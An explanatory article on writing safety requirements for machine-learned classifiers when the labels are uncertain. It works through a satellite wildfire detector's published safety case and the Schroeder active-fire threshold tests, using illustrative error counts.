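# Specifying Requirements for a Learned Classifier When the Ground Truth Is Uncertain: Label Noise and the Definition of a Detected Fire

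## From a hazard to a label: how a classifier comes to have a safety requirement

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or patches of a satellite image into fire or no fire. To build a learned classifier, engineers collect examples and attach an answer, called a label, to each one. They then run a training procedure that adjusts a mathematical model until its answers mostly match the labels, rather than writing the sorting rule themselves. They also use labeled examples held back from training to test how often the classifier is right.

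Some learned classifiers can hurt people when they make mistakes, so safety engineers write requirements for them, such as "detect 95% of real fires". Testing that requirement means counting real fires, but in practice the tester counts labels. Labels come from people or algorithms that make mistakes, and they also depend on what the labellers considered a fire.

A satellite wildfire detector illustrates the problem well because its makers published their full reasoning. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) presents the detector's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The team came from the University of York and Craft Prospect, a Glasgow space company. In their design, eight small satellites run the detector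 on board and send short text alerts to the ground when they find fires. On the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page, Murray Ireland of Craft Prospect describes the mission as simulated.

### Why the data carry part of the specification

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual mathematical description of training. It starts with a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and each y is its label, and assumes that some unknown function f produced every label from its input, so that y = f(x). Training looks for a function h that approximates f by adjusting h's parameters to make a loss function small. The loss function measures how far h's outputs are from the labels. Developers hope that h will also do well on inputs outside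 the list.

For the wildfire detector, x is an image tile of 48 by 48 pixels in three spectral bands, or 6,912 numbers, and y is a mask, a grid that marks each pixel as fire or not fire. The assumption about f is somewhat doubtful. Training uses only pairs of tiles and masks, not the fires themselves, so it will still return an h even if the labels contain mistakes or come from two labellers who define a fire differently.

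*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains why an engineer can't avoid this by writing f down when the task is to detect pedestrians. Defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head leaves the same difficulty, because each of those parts must then be defined in terms of pixel values. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and suggests that "person" would better reflect the intent. That seems right, since a car must also avoid someone in a wheelchair, but a programmer still couldn't implement it. Fire seems easier to define because it is hot, and researchers have written threshold rules for it. The main labels in the wildfire case come from rules of this kind, although a hot pixel is not necessarily a wildfire.

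So the examples partly replace the written specification used in ordinary software. Kuwajima and colleagues, in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), call training data a large, indirect part of the design specification, because engineers can design what goes into training but not what it will produce. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* concludes that a data set should therefore meet the standards that apply to written specification items, including correctness and consistency, which would make a wrong label a mistake in the specification.

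Someone still has to state what the classifier must do, because data cannot specify all of it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) observe in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that developers often like to leave requirements implicit in the data, but that this is poorly suited to safety. Accidents are rare, and a data set may hold few examples of the situations that lead to them.

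### From hazard to test result

Safety engineers begin with a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm, and derive requirements from it. Paterson and colleagues work through an example of a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. If the car misses a sign, it may not stop and may hit something. They suggest using a careful and competent human driver as the benchmark for how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable. Dividing that number by the number of signs the car will meet over that distance gives the tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the engineers can work out how many of those frames the detector has to get right, and they use the car's worst-case braking to work out how early it must do so. The resulting requirement is that the detector must correctly detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the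 frames in which one is within 80 metres. They also require false detections in fewer than 1% of frames, and a reported position within 1.2 metres of the true one.

Nothing in these requirements is specific to machine learning, and the numbers make sense only in the context of the whole car. For example, at 30 frames a second, a false detection in just under 1% of frames would mean a phantom stop sign every three or four seconds. That rate is acceptable only if another component combines evidence from many frames before the car brakes.

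The engineers then have to restate the requirements as something they can measure on the model. In the stop-sign example, a single requirement replaces all three. The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and accuracy of placement. The score measures placement by intersection over union (IoU) instead of in metres. IoU is the overlap between the detector's box and the labelled box, divided by the area the two cover together. Paterson and colleagues want a demonstration that a box bad enough to fail the score also breaks the 1.2-metre rule. For safety, it seems more important that a box that breaks the 1.2-metre rule fails the score, which an average over many images does not guarantee.

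Requirements on the data come next. One is that every labelled box must contain the entire stop sign, even where something hides part of it. If a branch covers half of a sign and the annotator boxes only the visible half, a detector that correctly boxes the whole sign gets an IoU of 0.5 and is penalised. The final test result is a comparison between two rectangles, and its relevance to collisions depends on every step in between. The wildfire case follows the same steps, from a missed or false emergency down to a pixel mask.

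AMLAS, the York method for assuring learned components, organises this work into six stages. In scoping, the team decides which system safety requirements fall on the learned component, and in what environment. In requirements assurance, they turn these into measurable requirements on performance and on robustness, meaning performance that holds up when rain, glare or sensor noise changes the input. In data management, they set requirements for the relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy of the data, where accuracy includes label quality, and produce separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification. In model learning, the developers train candidate models and choose one. In verification, that model is tested on data the developers have not seen, sometimes with mathematical proof as well. In deployment, the team checks that the requirements still hold once the model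 runs inside the real system. Each stage produces part of the safety case, and the team can return to an earlier stage after a bad result. AMLAS was built around supervised learning, which uses labels; *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn from reward. Paterson and colleagues still list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

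Practitioners seem to have particular trouble getting from data requirements to labels. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed people who build perception systems for cars and found that they struggled to specify requirements up front and to write specifications for data and annotations. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) reports that ambiguity, edge cases and inconsistency are among the main difficulties with annotation requirements in autonomous driving, and describes how flaws in those requirements pass into the labels and then into the finished system. According to *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025), data requirements typically cover properties such as size and balance but often overlook annotation, which should have its own requirements.

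In an example from the AMLAS guidance, a system must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. Such a requirement has to specify which point on the body the label records as the pedestrian's position. Hawkins and colleagues propose the part of the body closest to the roadway. Another team could reasonably choose the midpoint between the feet, and the same detector would then get a different score.

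### Four things called "ground truth"

Engineers commonly call the labels in a test "ground truth". Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traces the remote-sensing use of the phrase to military reconnaissance, citing documents from early 1964 in the CIA's archive. The dictionary definition that Woodhouse quotes covers both information from direct measurement at ground level and "the actual characteristics of a terrain being surveyed", so the term can mean either a measurement or the thing measured. The AMLAS guidance also uses it in both senses. In one note, labels provide the ground truth for assessing a model, but a few pages later the developers must check how well the labels represent the ground truth. Woodhouse regards the term as a colloquialism for an accepted reference value, which is a weaker standard than truth.

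It helps to distinguish the event in the world, the definition of which events count as fires, the label that a person or system recorded, and the classifier's output, because all four can differ for a single small fire.

Whether a satellite image tile contains a fire can depend on whether we go by the fire service's concerns, the definition in force, the label or the classifier's output. Suppose a farmer is burning off stubble on a strip of field 40 metres across, with a water tank standing by, as the satellite passes over. The fire service cares about wildfires, which are uncontrolled and unintended, so this is not a fire of the kind it cares about. If the definition in force covers any vegetation alight at the moment of the pass, the burning stubble is a fire under that definition. Thin cloud weakens the signal, and the algorithm that produces the labels records no fire. The classifier,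 given the same tile, reports one.

The test scores this detection as a false alarm, although under the definition the classifier was right and the label was wrong. For the fire service it was a false alarm regardless of the label, because the burn was controlled. Correcting the label would improve the test score without preventing any wasted trips. Excluding controlled burns from the definition would help the fire service more, but only if satellite data could show whether the farmer had the fire under control.

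A test can also miss a classifier's errors if the test labels contain the same errors. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had corrected the labels in their main data set by hand, and that intense heat in towns may be falsely labelled as fire. A classifier trained on such labels could well learn to report hot roofs as fires. A test against labels from the same source would then count those false detections as correct.

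### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester runs a fire classifier on 10,000 tiles and compares each output with the label. The count is invented for illustration.

| | Label: fire | Label: no fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: fire | 95 | 105 | 200 |
| Output: no fire | 5 | 9,795 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A false negative is a labelled fire that the classifier missed, and there are 5. A false positive is a reported fire where the label is "no fire", and there are 105. The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

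- Omission error is the share of fires missed, 5/100 or 5%. Recall is the share found, 95/100 or 95%. Remote-sensing papers often call recall "producer's accuracy", and medical papers call it sensitivity.
- Commission error is the share of reported fires that are not fires, 105/200 or 52.5%. Precision, or "user's accuracy", is the rest, 95/200 or 47.5%.
- Specificity is the share of no-fire tiles that the classifier left alone, 9,795/9,900 or about 98.9%.
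- Prevalence is the share of all tiles that contain a fire, 100/10,000 or 1%.

The same 105 false positives look negligible as a share of the no-fire tiles and alarming as a share of the alerts. Writers use "false positive rate" for either figure, so a requirement that contains the phrase should give the denominator.

Precision also depends heavily on prevalence. If fires appeared in 10% of the tiles, with recall and specificity unchanged, the classifier would find 950 of 1,000 fires and raise about 95 false alarms, for a precision near 91%. A test set enriched with fires will therefore make alerts look more trustworthy than they would be in service. Overall accuracy, the share of all tiles classified correctly, is an even worse guide for rare events. Giles Foody warns in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) that it can make a poor classifier look good when classes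 are unbalanced. At the original prevalence of 1%, the classifier's accuracy is 98.9%, slightly below the 99% that a program would score by never reporting a fire.

Recall alone is no safer as a requirement, since a program that reports fire everywhere has a recall of 100%. That is one reason safety engineers limit both misses and false alarms. Even then, every error of a given kind counts the same, though Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30.

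All of these figures measure agreement between outputs and labels. The classifier in the table has a recall of exactly 95%, so it just meets a requirement to detect 95% of fires. Suppose one of the 9,795 tiles where both the output and the label are "no fire" actually contains a fire. Correcting that one label out of 10,000 brings the number of fires to 101, of which the classifier has found 95, so its recall drops to 94.1% and it fails the requirement.

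## The requirements written for a satellite wildfire detector

Hawkins and colleagues planned their detector for eight CubeSats, a standard small satellite format, orbiting 450 km above the Earth. Each satellite carries a camera that records several bands of visible and infrared light, much like the instruments on the American Landsat 8 and European Sentinel-2 satellites. The camera takes a frame every five seconds as the satellite passes over Oregon, the case study region. Onboard software cuts each frame into tiles, and a neural network produces a fire mask for each tile. Text alerts give the location and time of any fire, and a ground station passes them to the fire service.

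The satellite can send text alerts much faster than images. A frame takes up about 20.4 megabytes and an alert about 5 kilobytes, so over a 10-megabit-per-second link, 30 alerts take 0.12 seconds, while 30 frames would fill an entire eight-minute pass over the ground station. The drawback is that the fire service first receives the network's conclusion without the image it is based on.

### Two hazards and four system requirements

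The team identified two hazards. Emergency services could miss an emergency, or they could go to a false one, which would keep crews away from real fires. Frequent false alerts might also lead operators to ignore genuine ones or switch the system off. The team wrote four requirements for the whole service, including its satellites, ground station and communications:

1. It must locate an active wildfire to within 200 metres of its true position.
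2. It must inform emergency services within 3 hours of the wildfire starting.
3. It must identify 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite instrument captures in the area of interest.
4. It must not falsely report active wildfires more often than the existing service, NASA's Fire Information for Resource Management System (FIRMS), for which the team used an average of 52 false reports a month.

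The team made the learned component partly responsible for location, detection and false alerts. They kept the 3-hour limit at system level because meeting it depends mostly on how often a satellite passes over and how fast messages travel. *A Modular Toolbox for On-Board Data Processing and Information Extraction* (Ireland, Donnell and colleagues, 2022) reported meeting that limit with 188 satellites and one ground station. The eight satellites in the later safety case would presumably take much longer than 3 hours.

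The 3-hour limit would be hard to test in any case, because it is measured from ignition and a satellite can only record when it first detected the fire. The detector also works only in daylight, so it could not report a fire that starts at dusk within three hours.

### Four requirements on the learned component

The next step was to restate the system requirements for the neural network. Hawkins and colleagues call the results machine learning safety requirements, or MLSRs:

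- **MLSR1:** every point of the network's fire mask must be less than 6 pixels outside the boundary of the real fire.
- **MLSR2:** the component must correctly identify "a fire that satisfies the Schroeder conditions", when one is present in a frame, "for 95% of real fires".
- **MLSR3:** the component must not report a fire in a frame that has no "real active fire" more than 52 times a month.
- **MLSR4:** the component must meet the performance requirements across a listed range of land types, fire sizes, weather and other conditions.

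MLSR1 comes from the 200-metre limit. With pixels 30 metres across, 6 pixels are 180 metres, which leaves 20 metres for every other source of error, such as a mistake about where the camera was pointing. The University of York's *Defining understanding requirements*, guidance from the same project, assumes that images match the expected ground location. The conversion from metres to pixels also depends on the camera's resolution, which Hawkins and colleagues give as 10 metres per pixel at best. At that resolution, 6 pixels would be only 60 metres, so the requirement would be stricter than necessary. That isn't dangerous, but a limit in metres would have avoided the ambiguity.

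MLSR1 also sets no limit on how much of the fire the mask can leave out. It limits only how far the mask can extend beyond the fire, so a single correct pixel inside a fire two kilometres long would satisfy it. That pixel is probably enough for a crew to find the fire, but not to locate its far edge.

### Two definitions in one sentence

*Assuring the use of AI in wildfire management* (Hawkins, 2023) describes specifying the safety requirements correctly as one of the most challenging parts of assuring machine learning. MLSR2 illustrates the difficulty because it uses both a set of conditions and "real fires" to describe what the component must find. The conditions are threshold tests that Wilfrid Schroeder and colleagues published in 2016 for deciding whether a Landsat 8 pixel contains active fire. The tests can flag a pixel with no fire on the ground or miss a real fire.

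An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 actual fires, of which 900 satisfy the Schroeder conditions, and 100 hot factory roofs that also satisfy them. The component marks 850 of those 900 fires, all 100 roofs, and none of the fainter fires. Whether it passes depends on what "real fires" means:

- **Anything that satisfies the conditions.** The tester runs the threshold tests over the images and checks how many of the resulting "fires" the component found. Nobody needs to know what was on the ground. The component found 950 of 1,000, or 95%, and passes.
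- **Actual fires that also satisfy the conditions.** The tester starts with the same list but needs other evidence, such as fire service records, to remove the roofs. The component found 850 of 900, or 94.4%, and narrowly fails.
- **All actual fires in the images.** Here the Schroeder conditions only describe the kind of signal the component should recognise. The tester needs a list of fires from a source that doesn't rely on the conditions, including small fires and fires under cloud. The component found 850 of 1,000, or 85%, and fails clearly. No component that recognises only fires satisfying the conditions could score above 90%.

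The team probably meant actual fires that also satisfy the conditions, because they separately ruled weaker fires out of scope. But their main test compared the network's masks with labels generated by an algorithm, in effect treating whatever met the algorithm's conditions as a fire. If the Schroeder conditions define a real fire, an ordinary program that applied them would score 100%, and the test would measure how well the network imitates an algorithm. The network could still be useful because it needs only three spectral bands, while the algorithm used seven plus other data about each image.

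The phrase "in a frame" adds another ambiguity. Identifying "the presence of a fire" in a frame sounds like giving one yes-or-no answer per image, but "95% of real fires" refers to individual fires, and a frame covering many kilometres may contain several.

The mixed wording may reflect the order in which the team worked. According to the University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, the team revised the details of the component's requirements as they settled on the training data and the network design. Labelled satellite images were scarce, and the labels on those they found came from threshold tests. Naming a published set of thresholds in the requirement made it testable with the data they had, but also let the available data influence what counted as a fire.

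### From an emergency to a fire

The event that the detector is supposed to find also changes between levels of the safety case and between documents. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* describes the hazards in terms of wildfires, where the safety case has emergencies. The rest of the wording varies as follows:

| Where the wording appears | What the detector must find |
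|---|---|
| Hazards in the safety case | "an emergency" |
| Hazards in the York guidance | "wildfire" |
| System requirements in the safety case | "active wildfire" |
| System requirements in the York guidance | "visible active fire" |
| MLSR1 | "the real fire" |
| MLSR2 | "a fire that satisfies the Schroeder conditions"; "real fires" |
| MLSR3 | "real active fire" |

Some of these differences would change a test result. An active fire is anything burning as the satellite passes, so it includes the farmer's controlled stubble burn. If the network reports that burn, the alert is correct under MLSR3 because the frame contains an active fire, but false under the system requirement in the safety case, which concerns active wildfires. During the months when farmers burn their fields, the component could therefore meet MLSR3 while the service exceeded its limit on false alerts.

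The word "visible" affects which fires count as missed. Suppose the satellite photographs an area where thick cloud hides a wildfire. Under the York wording, the fire doesn't count because it wasn't visible. In the safety case, the 95% applies to active wildfires "acquired by the satellite instrument", and it is unclear whether an instrument that photographed only the cloud has acquired the fire beneath it. A tester who includes such fires will report a lower detection rate than one who leaves them out, especially in a cloudy month.

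In its guidance on implementation, the University of York says the goal is to alert emergency services only to "uncontrolled and unintentional fires", but accepts that the network can't tell these apart from other fires. The team therefore had the satellite send a compressed image with the text alert, so that an expert on the ground could judge whether the fire needed a response.

This division of labour seems sensible and would probably work well for a steelworks, but less well for the stubble burn, where the evidence of control might be a water tank much smaller than a pixel. None of the four system requirements specifies how often the expert must be right or how quickly they must decide, so the published requirements leave the distinction between a fire and an emergency largely untested.

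### Fires outside the scope

MLSR4 refers to a table of conditions under which the component must meet its other requirements. Hawkins and colleagues also use the table to mark what the component does not have to handle:

| Factor | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Land type | Temperate rainforest, agricultural, urban, industrial, grassland | Desert, sea |
| Fire size | Three classes, starting at 30 by 30 m, 60 by 60 m and 90 by 90 m | Below 30 by 30 m |
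| Fire intensity | Above the Schroeder conditions | Below the Schroeder conditions |
| Cloud | Every level, from none to more than 80% of the tile | Nothing |
| Time of day | 7–9 am, 12–2 pm, 4–6 pm | Night |
| Time of year | All four seasons | Nothing |

The table leaves many fires unclassified. Its only forest type is temperate rainforest, although drier pine forest is common in eastern Oregon. Wildfires often spread as lines, and the table does not make clear whether a line of flames 200 metres long and 10 metres deep counts as smaller or larger than 30 by 30 metres. The table also omits the hours between 9 am and noon. Landsat 8, which supplied the training images, crosses the equator at about 10 am local solar time, so it is hard to see how the team could have obtained late-afternoon images from it.

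The factors also interact. A fire hidden by cloud won't satisfy the Schroeder conditions, so a tester who applies the intensity limit would drop it from the count, which makes including tiles with more than 80% cloud less demanding than it looks. A small but very hot fire may satisfy the conditions, and so count under MLSR2, but be too small for the table. The separate team that chose images to verify the finished component picked fires that were either under 30 metres or over 100 metres at their longest. The smaller fires were therefore outside the scope, and the team selected no images to represent the 30-to-60-metre and 60-to-90-metre classes.

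The requirements are also unclear about whether the component must detect 95% of fires overall or 95% in every class. The in-scope classes can combine in 1,800 ways (five land types, three sizes, two intensities, five cloud levels, three times of day and four seasons), and a component could reach 95% overall while missing most fires in one of those combinations. MLSR4 requires the performance targets to hold "for all data" across the classes, which can be read as either allowing or ruling out such a result.

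Excluding fires below the Schroeder conditions is a safety decision as well as a technical one. Wildfires start small, and the main reason to send alerts from orbit is to reach them early. The component could miss every excluded fire and still satisfy MLSR2, but the danger to people nearby would be the same as if those fires were in scope.

There are reasonable arguments for the exclusion. Requiring a camera to find fires it can't register would be pointless, and a more sensitive detector would probably raise more false alerts. Hawkins and colleagues also point out that responders would have other sources of information. But to show that the exclusion is acceptable, the team would need to know how many emergencies begin below the thresholds, how long they stay there, and who else would find them in the meantime. They justify MLSR4 by saying that these factors affect how well fire detection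 works, which is a good reason to test across the factors but not to leave any fires out. The fire service seems better placed than the developers to decide which fires it can accept learning about late.

### Requirements on the labels

The team also wrote ten requirements for the data, of which four concern the accuracy of the labels:

- **DR6:** every mask must be large enough to include the whole fire.
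- **DR7:** no mask may be more than 6 pixels larger, in any dimension, than the smallest mask that would include the whole fire.
- **DR8:** every data sample that contains a fire must have a correct label.
- **DR9:** the labelled position of a fire must be no more than 6 pixels outside the boundary of the real fire.

DR9 allows the labels the same error that MLSR1 allows the network, and the two errors can add up. Suppose a label extends 6 pixels beyond the real fire, as DR9 allows, and the network's mask extends another 5 pixels beyond the label. A tester comparing the mask with the label would find an error of 5 pixels and pass it. The mask would actually reach 11 pixels, or 330 metres, beyond the fire, which is over the 200-metre limit. To keep the total error within 200 metres, the team would have to divide the allowance between the label and the network, for example 3 pixels each.

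The tolerance is very loose for small fires. A fire of 30 by 30 metres can fit in one pixel, but under DR7 its mask could be 7 by 7 pixels. A one-pixel mask and a 49-pixel mask could therefore both be acceptable labels for the same fire. Their intersection over union would be 1/49, or about 0.02, which would count as almost complete disagreement in most tests.

DR8 is strict but incomplete. Read literally, it applies only to samples that contain fires, so it doesn't cover a hot roof labelled as a fire. The team's stated concern was fires without labels. DR8 also doesn't define "correctly". Labelling the stubble burn as a fire would be correct if the target is active fires but wrong if it is wildfires, so nobody can check DR8 without first choosing one of the definitions used elsewhere in the safety case.

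### Since the safety case

When Hawkins and colleagues published in 2023, the detector was not yet on a satellite. They had tested it on the ground with simulated passes over Oregon, and the University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)* page describes the project's result as a demonstration system. They planned to develop the deployment part of the safety case further and to study how updates and changes in operation would affect it. In October 2023 Hawkins described maintaining such a safety case over a system's lifetime as a continuing research question. No extended version appears to have followed.

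Craft Prospect has continued to develop the underlying technology. In *A Modular, Reconfigurable and Portable Framework for On-Board Data Processing*, Ireland, Crawshaw and colleagues (2023) presented wildfire alerts as a case study and expected full applications of their software to fly from 2024. *Case Study Craft Prospect* (2026), from the UK's Centre for Earth Observation Instrumentation, gives October 2026 as the planned launch date for the company's new Context Imager, which is mainly for identifying cloud, and lists wildfire detection as another possible use. There appears to be no public record of the wildfire detector itself operating in orbit.

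SmartSat CRC (2026), an Australian research centre, reports that a small model for detecting bushfire smoke has worked on board a satellite. Smoke can drift a long way from the fire, so the 200-metre location requirement would need rewriting for such a detector.

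## What counts as a fire

The Schroeder conditions, which MLSR2 cites, are a set of inequalities about the light in a satellite image. Satisfying them is one of several things "fire" can mean.

Combustion is a chemical reaction in which fuel combines with oxygen and releases heat, either with flames or by smouldering without them. A thermal anomaly is a spot that gives off far more heat than its surroundings, such as a bonfire, a furnace or a lava flow. An active fire pixel is a square of a satellite image that an algorithm has marked as fire. An active fire is anything burning when the satellite passes. A wildfire is an uncontrolled, unintended fire.

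These categories overlap but are not interchangeable. Lava is a thermal anomaly but not a fire, and a wildfire under dense trees may produce no anomaly that a satellite can measure. Testers tend to rely on active fire pixels because an algorithm can identify them in thousands of images without anyone visiting the sites.

In *Active fire detection using Landsat-8/OLI data*, Schroeder, Oliva and colleagues (2016) were looking for a broad range of heat sources, and they report as a success that their algorithm found gas flares and active volcanoes as well as burning vegetation. That makes sense for scientists who map heat, but a fire service has little use for an alert about a volcano.

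### The daytime tests

Landsat 8 passes over the same place every 16 days and records it in pixels 30 metres across. The algorithm uses seven of its channels, each covering a narrow range of wavelengths. Fires glow strongly in channel 7, which records short-wave infrared light at about 2.2 micrometres, but barely affect channel 5, which records near-infrared light. By day, channel 7 also picks up sunlight reflected from the ground, so a high reading could come from a fire or bright soil. Over land with no fire, readings in the two channels tend to rise and fall together. A channel 7 reading far above the channel 5 reading therefore suggests heat.

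The tests use reflectance, written ρ, which is the light leaving a pixel as a fraction of the sunlight arriving. A fire emits light, which raises the calculated reflectance even though the ground reflects no more sunlight than before. R75 is the reflectance in channel 7 divided by the reflectance in channel 5.

A pixel counts as an unambiguous fire if it meets all three of these conditions:

- R75 > 2.5
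- ρ7 − ρ5 > 0.3
- ρ7 > 0.5

Very intense fires can fail this test because they overload the channel 7 detector, which may then record a false low value. Schroeder and colleagues show this in an image of California's Rim fire from August 2013, where channel 7 readings near the core were close to zero inside a ring of saturated pixels. They added a test for such oversaturated pixels:

- ρ6 > 0.8 and ρ1 < 0.2, and
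- either ρ5 > 0.4 or ρ7 < 0.1

Channel 6 is another short-wave infrared channel, and channel 1 records deep blue light. A pixel can count as fire because channel 7 is either very bright or unusually dark.

Many real fires are too small or too cool for either test. The algorithm looks for them with a relaxed test, which selects candidates for closer examination:

- R75 > 1.8
- ρ7 − ρ5 > 0.17

It then compares each candidate with a square of 61 by 61 pixels centred on it, an area about 1.8 kilometres across. The candidate must meet three more conditions:

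- R75 > the background mean of R75, plus 0.8 or three standard deviations, whichever is larger
- ρ7 > the background mean of ρ7, plus 0.08 or three standard deviations, whichever is larger
- R76 > 1.6, where R76 is ρ7 divided by ρ6

The standard deviation measures how much the background pixels vary. When the surroundings are uniform, it is small, and the fixed minimums of 0.8 and 0.08 stop trivial differences from counting as fires. A candidate in patchy surroundings has to differ more from the background because the standard deviation is larger. The background excludes water, unambiguous fires and pixels without a positive channel 7 reading.

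### One pixel with two labels

A pixel with a reflectance of 0.45 in channel 7, 0.20 in channel 5 and 0.25 in channel 6 has an R75 of 0.45/0.20 = 2.25 and a difference of 0.25 between channels 7 and 5. The pixel narrowly fails every part of the unambiguous test, and its channel 6 value is far too low for the oversaturation test. It passes the relaxed test, and its R76 of 1.8 is above the required 1.6.

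Suppose that the background has a mean channel 7 reflectance of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The pixel then needs more than 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 in channel 7, which it has. The label now depends entirely on how much R75 varies in the surrounding land:

| | Uniform surroundings | Patchy surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Background mean of R75 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation of R75 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
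| Three standard deviations | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Required margin above the mean | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| R75 that the pixel must exceed | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| R75 of the pixel | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Label | Fire | Not fire |

The rule can label the same heat "fire" or "not fire", and the label changes at a standard deviation of 0.35. A newly ploughed field 800 metres from the flames could cause the change. If something is burning in the pixel, "not fire" is false even though the rule was applied correctly.

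As Schroeder and colleagues describe it, the background excludes only unambiguous fires, so weaker fire pixels stay in. Several weak fires close together could raise the background's mean and standard deviation, making each one harder to detect.

Hawkins and colleagues call the conditions "an accepted threshold" for labelling active fires and use them to exclude low-intensity fires, but the conditions don't define a fixed level of intensity. The fire in the worked example would be in scope in uniform country but out of scope in patchy country, although it is equally hot and dangerous in both.

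The neural network also lacks some of the information that the tests use. Its three bands are blue and the two short-wave infrared channels, so it can't calculate R75, which needs channel 5. Its tiles are 48 pixels wide, narrower than the 61-pixel background square. If the labels came from the full daytime tests, two identical tiles could have different correct masks because the land around them differed. The usual description of training assumes that the label is a function of the input, which would not be true here. The network could still learn which label is more likely, but no amount of training would let it get every such pixel right.

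A requirement that cites these conditions must also specify how to calculate reflectance. Schroeder and colleagues set their thresholds for values not corrected for the sun's elevation. A common correction divides reflectance by the sine of that elevation, which doubles every value when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. This leaves the ratios between channels unchanged but doubles the differences. A pixel with 0.30 in channel 7 and 0.115 in channel 5 fails the unambiguous test, but passes after the correction raises those values to 0.60 and 0.23. Two testers who calculate reflectance differently could therefore disagree about that pixel, even though both say they applied the Schroeder conditions.

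### The night test and the smallest detectable fire

At night there is no reflected sunlight to separate from the fire's own light, so Schroeder and colleagues use a single test. A pixel counts as fire if its channel 7 radiance, the light reaching the sensor from that direction, exceeds 1 watt per square metre per steradian per micrometre. The algorithm does not compare the pixel with its surroundings.

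One nighttime image covered gas wells in North Dakota, where operators burn off unwanted gas. Every detection matched a visible flare stack. One site gave off a signal of 0.55 units, about half the threshold, and was not labeled a fire. It may well have been a flare burning low, in which case the rule excluded a real flame.

Schroeder and colleagues estimated the smallest fire the daytime tests can find by adding simulated fires to real images. They chose 25 pixels in each of 12 images from around the world, varied the burning area from 1 to 150 square metres and the temperature from 400 to 1,200 kelvin, and ran the algorithm on the 3.6 million resulting cases. For wood burning at about 950 kelvin (roughly 680°C), a fire of around 4 square metres had a 50% chance of being detected. A separate calculation for the night test gave a limit of about 1 square metre.

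These limits are a best case. The simulations left out clouds, thick smoke and the spread of light between neighbouring pixels in the sensor. Each simulated fire had a single temperature, although real fires usually mix flames with embers, and the night calculation assumed an almost completely dark background. The US National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG) lists cloud, heavy smoke and the timing of the satellite pass among the things that can prevent detection. The daytime figure is also the size at which a fire has a 50% chance of being detected, and a 95% chance would require a larger fire.

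Two field experiments support the finding that very small fires are detectable. A wood fire of 11 by 13 metres in Germany and one of 3 by 10 metres in Brazil were both burning as Landsat 8 passed, and the algorithm marked two pixels for each. Two pixels cover 1,800 square metres, 60 times the area of the Brazilian fire, so an active fire pixel gives little information about how much of the ground is burning. Both fires satisfied the Schroeder conditions, but both would be too small to fall within the York detector's scope.

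### Checking earlier images

A single image often can't show whether a hot spot is a vegetation fire or a factory. Schroeder and colleagues therefore compare each detection with images of the same place from up to 11 passes in the previous 176 days.

If the algorithm has already found fire in the same pixel during that period, it relabels the new detection as a persistent source, because vegetation in a 30-metre square normally burns up within a few days, while a gas flare or steel mill stays hot for months. If there was no earlier detection, the algorithm averages the pixel's channel 7 reflectance over the cloud-free images. If the average is above 0.2, it labels the pixel a bright surface, such as bare soil or a reflective roof, which can resemble a fire when the sun strikes it at a certain angle.

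In an image of Iraqi oil fields, these checks relabelled 1,289 of 1,400 fire pixels, including all the gas flares. In an industrial part of China, they relabelled 153 of 179, split about evenly between persistent sources and bright surfaces. They changed only 3 of 7,154 pixels in a South African image dominated by large wildfires, and none of 3,533 in a similar Australian image. The checks separate many industrial sites from vegetation fires, though they missed some factories. The algorithm's error rates belong with the other label errors.

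The checks can also reject a real fire. Schroeder and colleagues mention charcoal pits and places where people repeatedly pile and burn vegetation. A wildfire that crossed such a place would get the same "persistent source" label if the earlier burn fell within the 176 days. A new factory has no history, so its first hot day may look like a fire. Cloud also shortens the record. In Argentina and northern India, fewer than five of the 11 earlier images were usable.

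It is unclear whether "the Schroeder conditions" in the York requirement include these history checks. The University of York describes the conditions only as "sensor tuned conditions" for active fire detection. The labels in the main data set came from seven bands, which seems to match the daytime tests on a single image. The team's warning about false fire labels in towns also suggests that nobody had applied the history checks. Detecting a steel mill as a fire could then be correct under the daytime tests but an error under the full procedure. The network receives one image at a time, so it cannot check a pixel's history.

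### Other definitions of an active fire

*Active Fire Detection in Landsat-8 Imagery* (2021) introduced a large set of images labelled by three fire detection algorithms, and a smaller set labelled by hand. So even for a single satellite, there is more than one accepted way to mark a fire.

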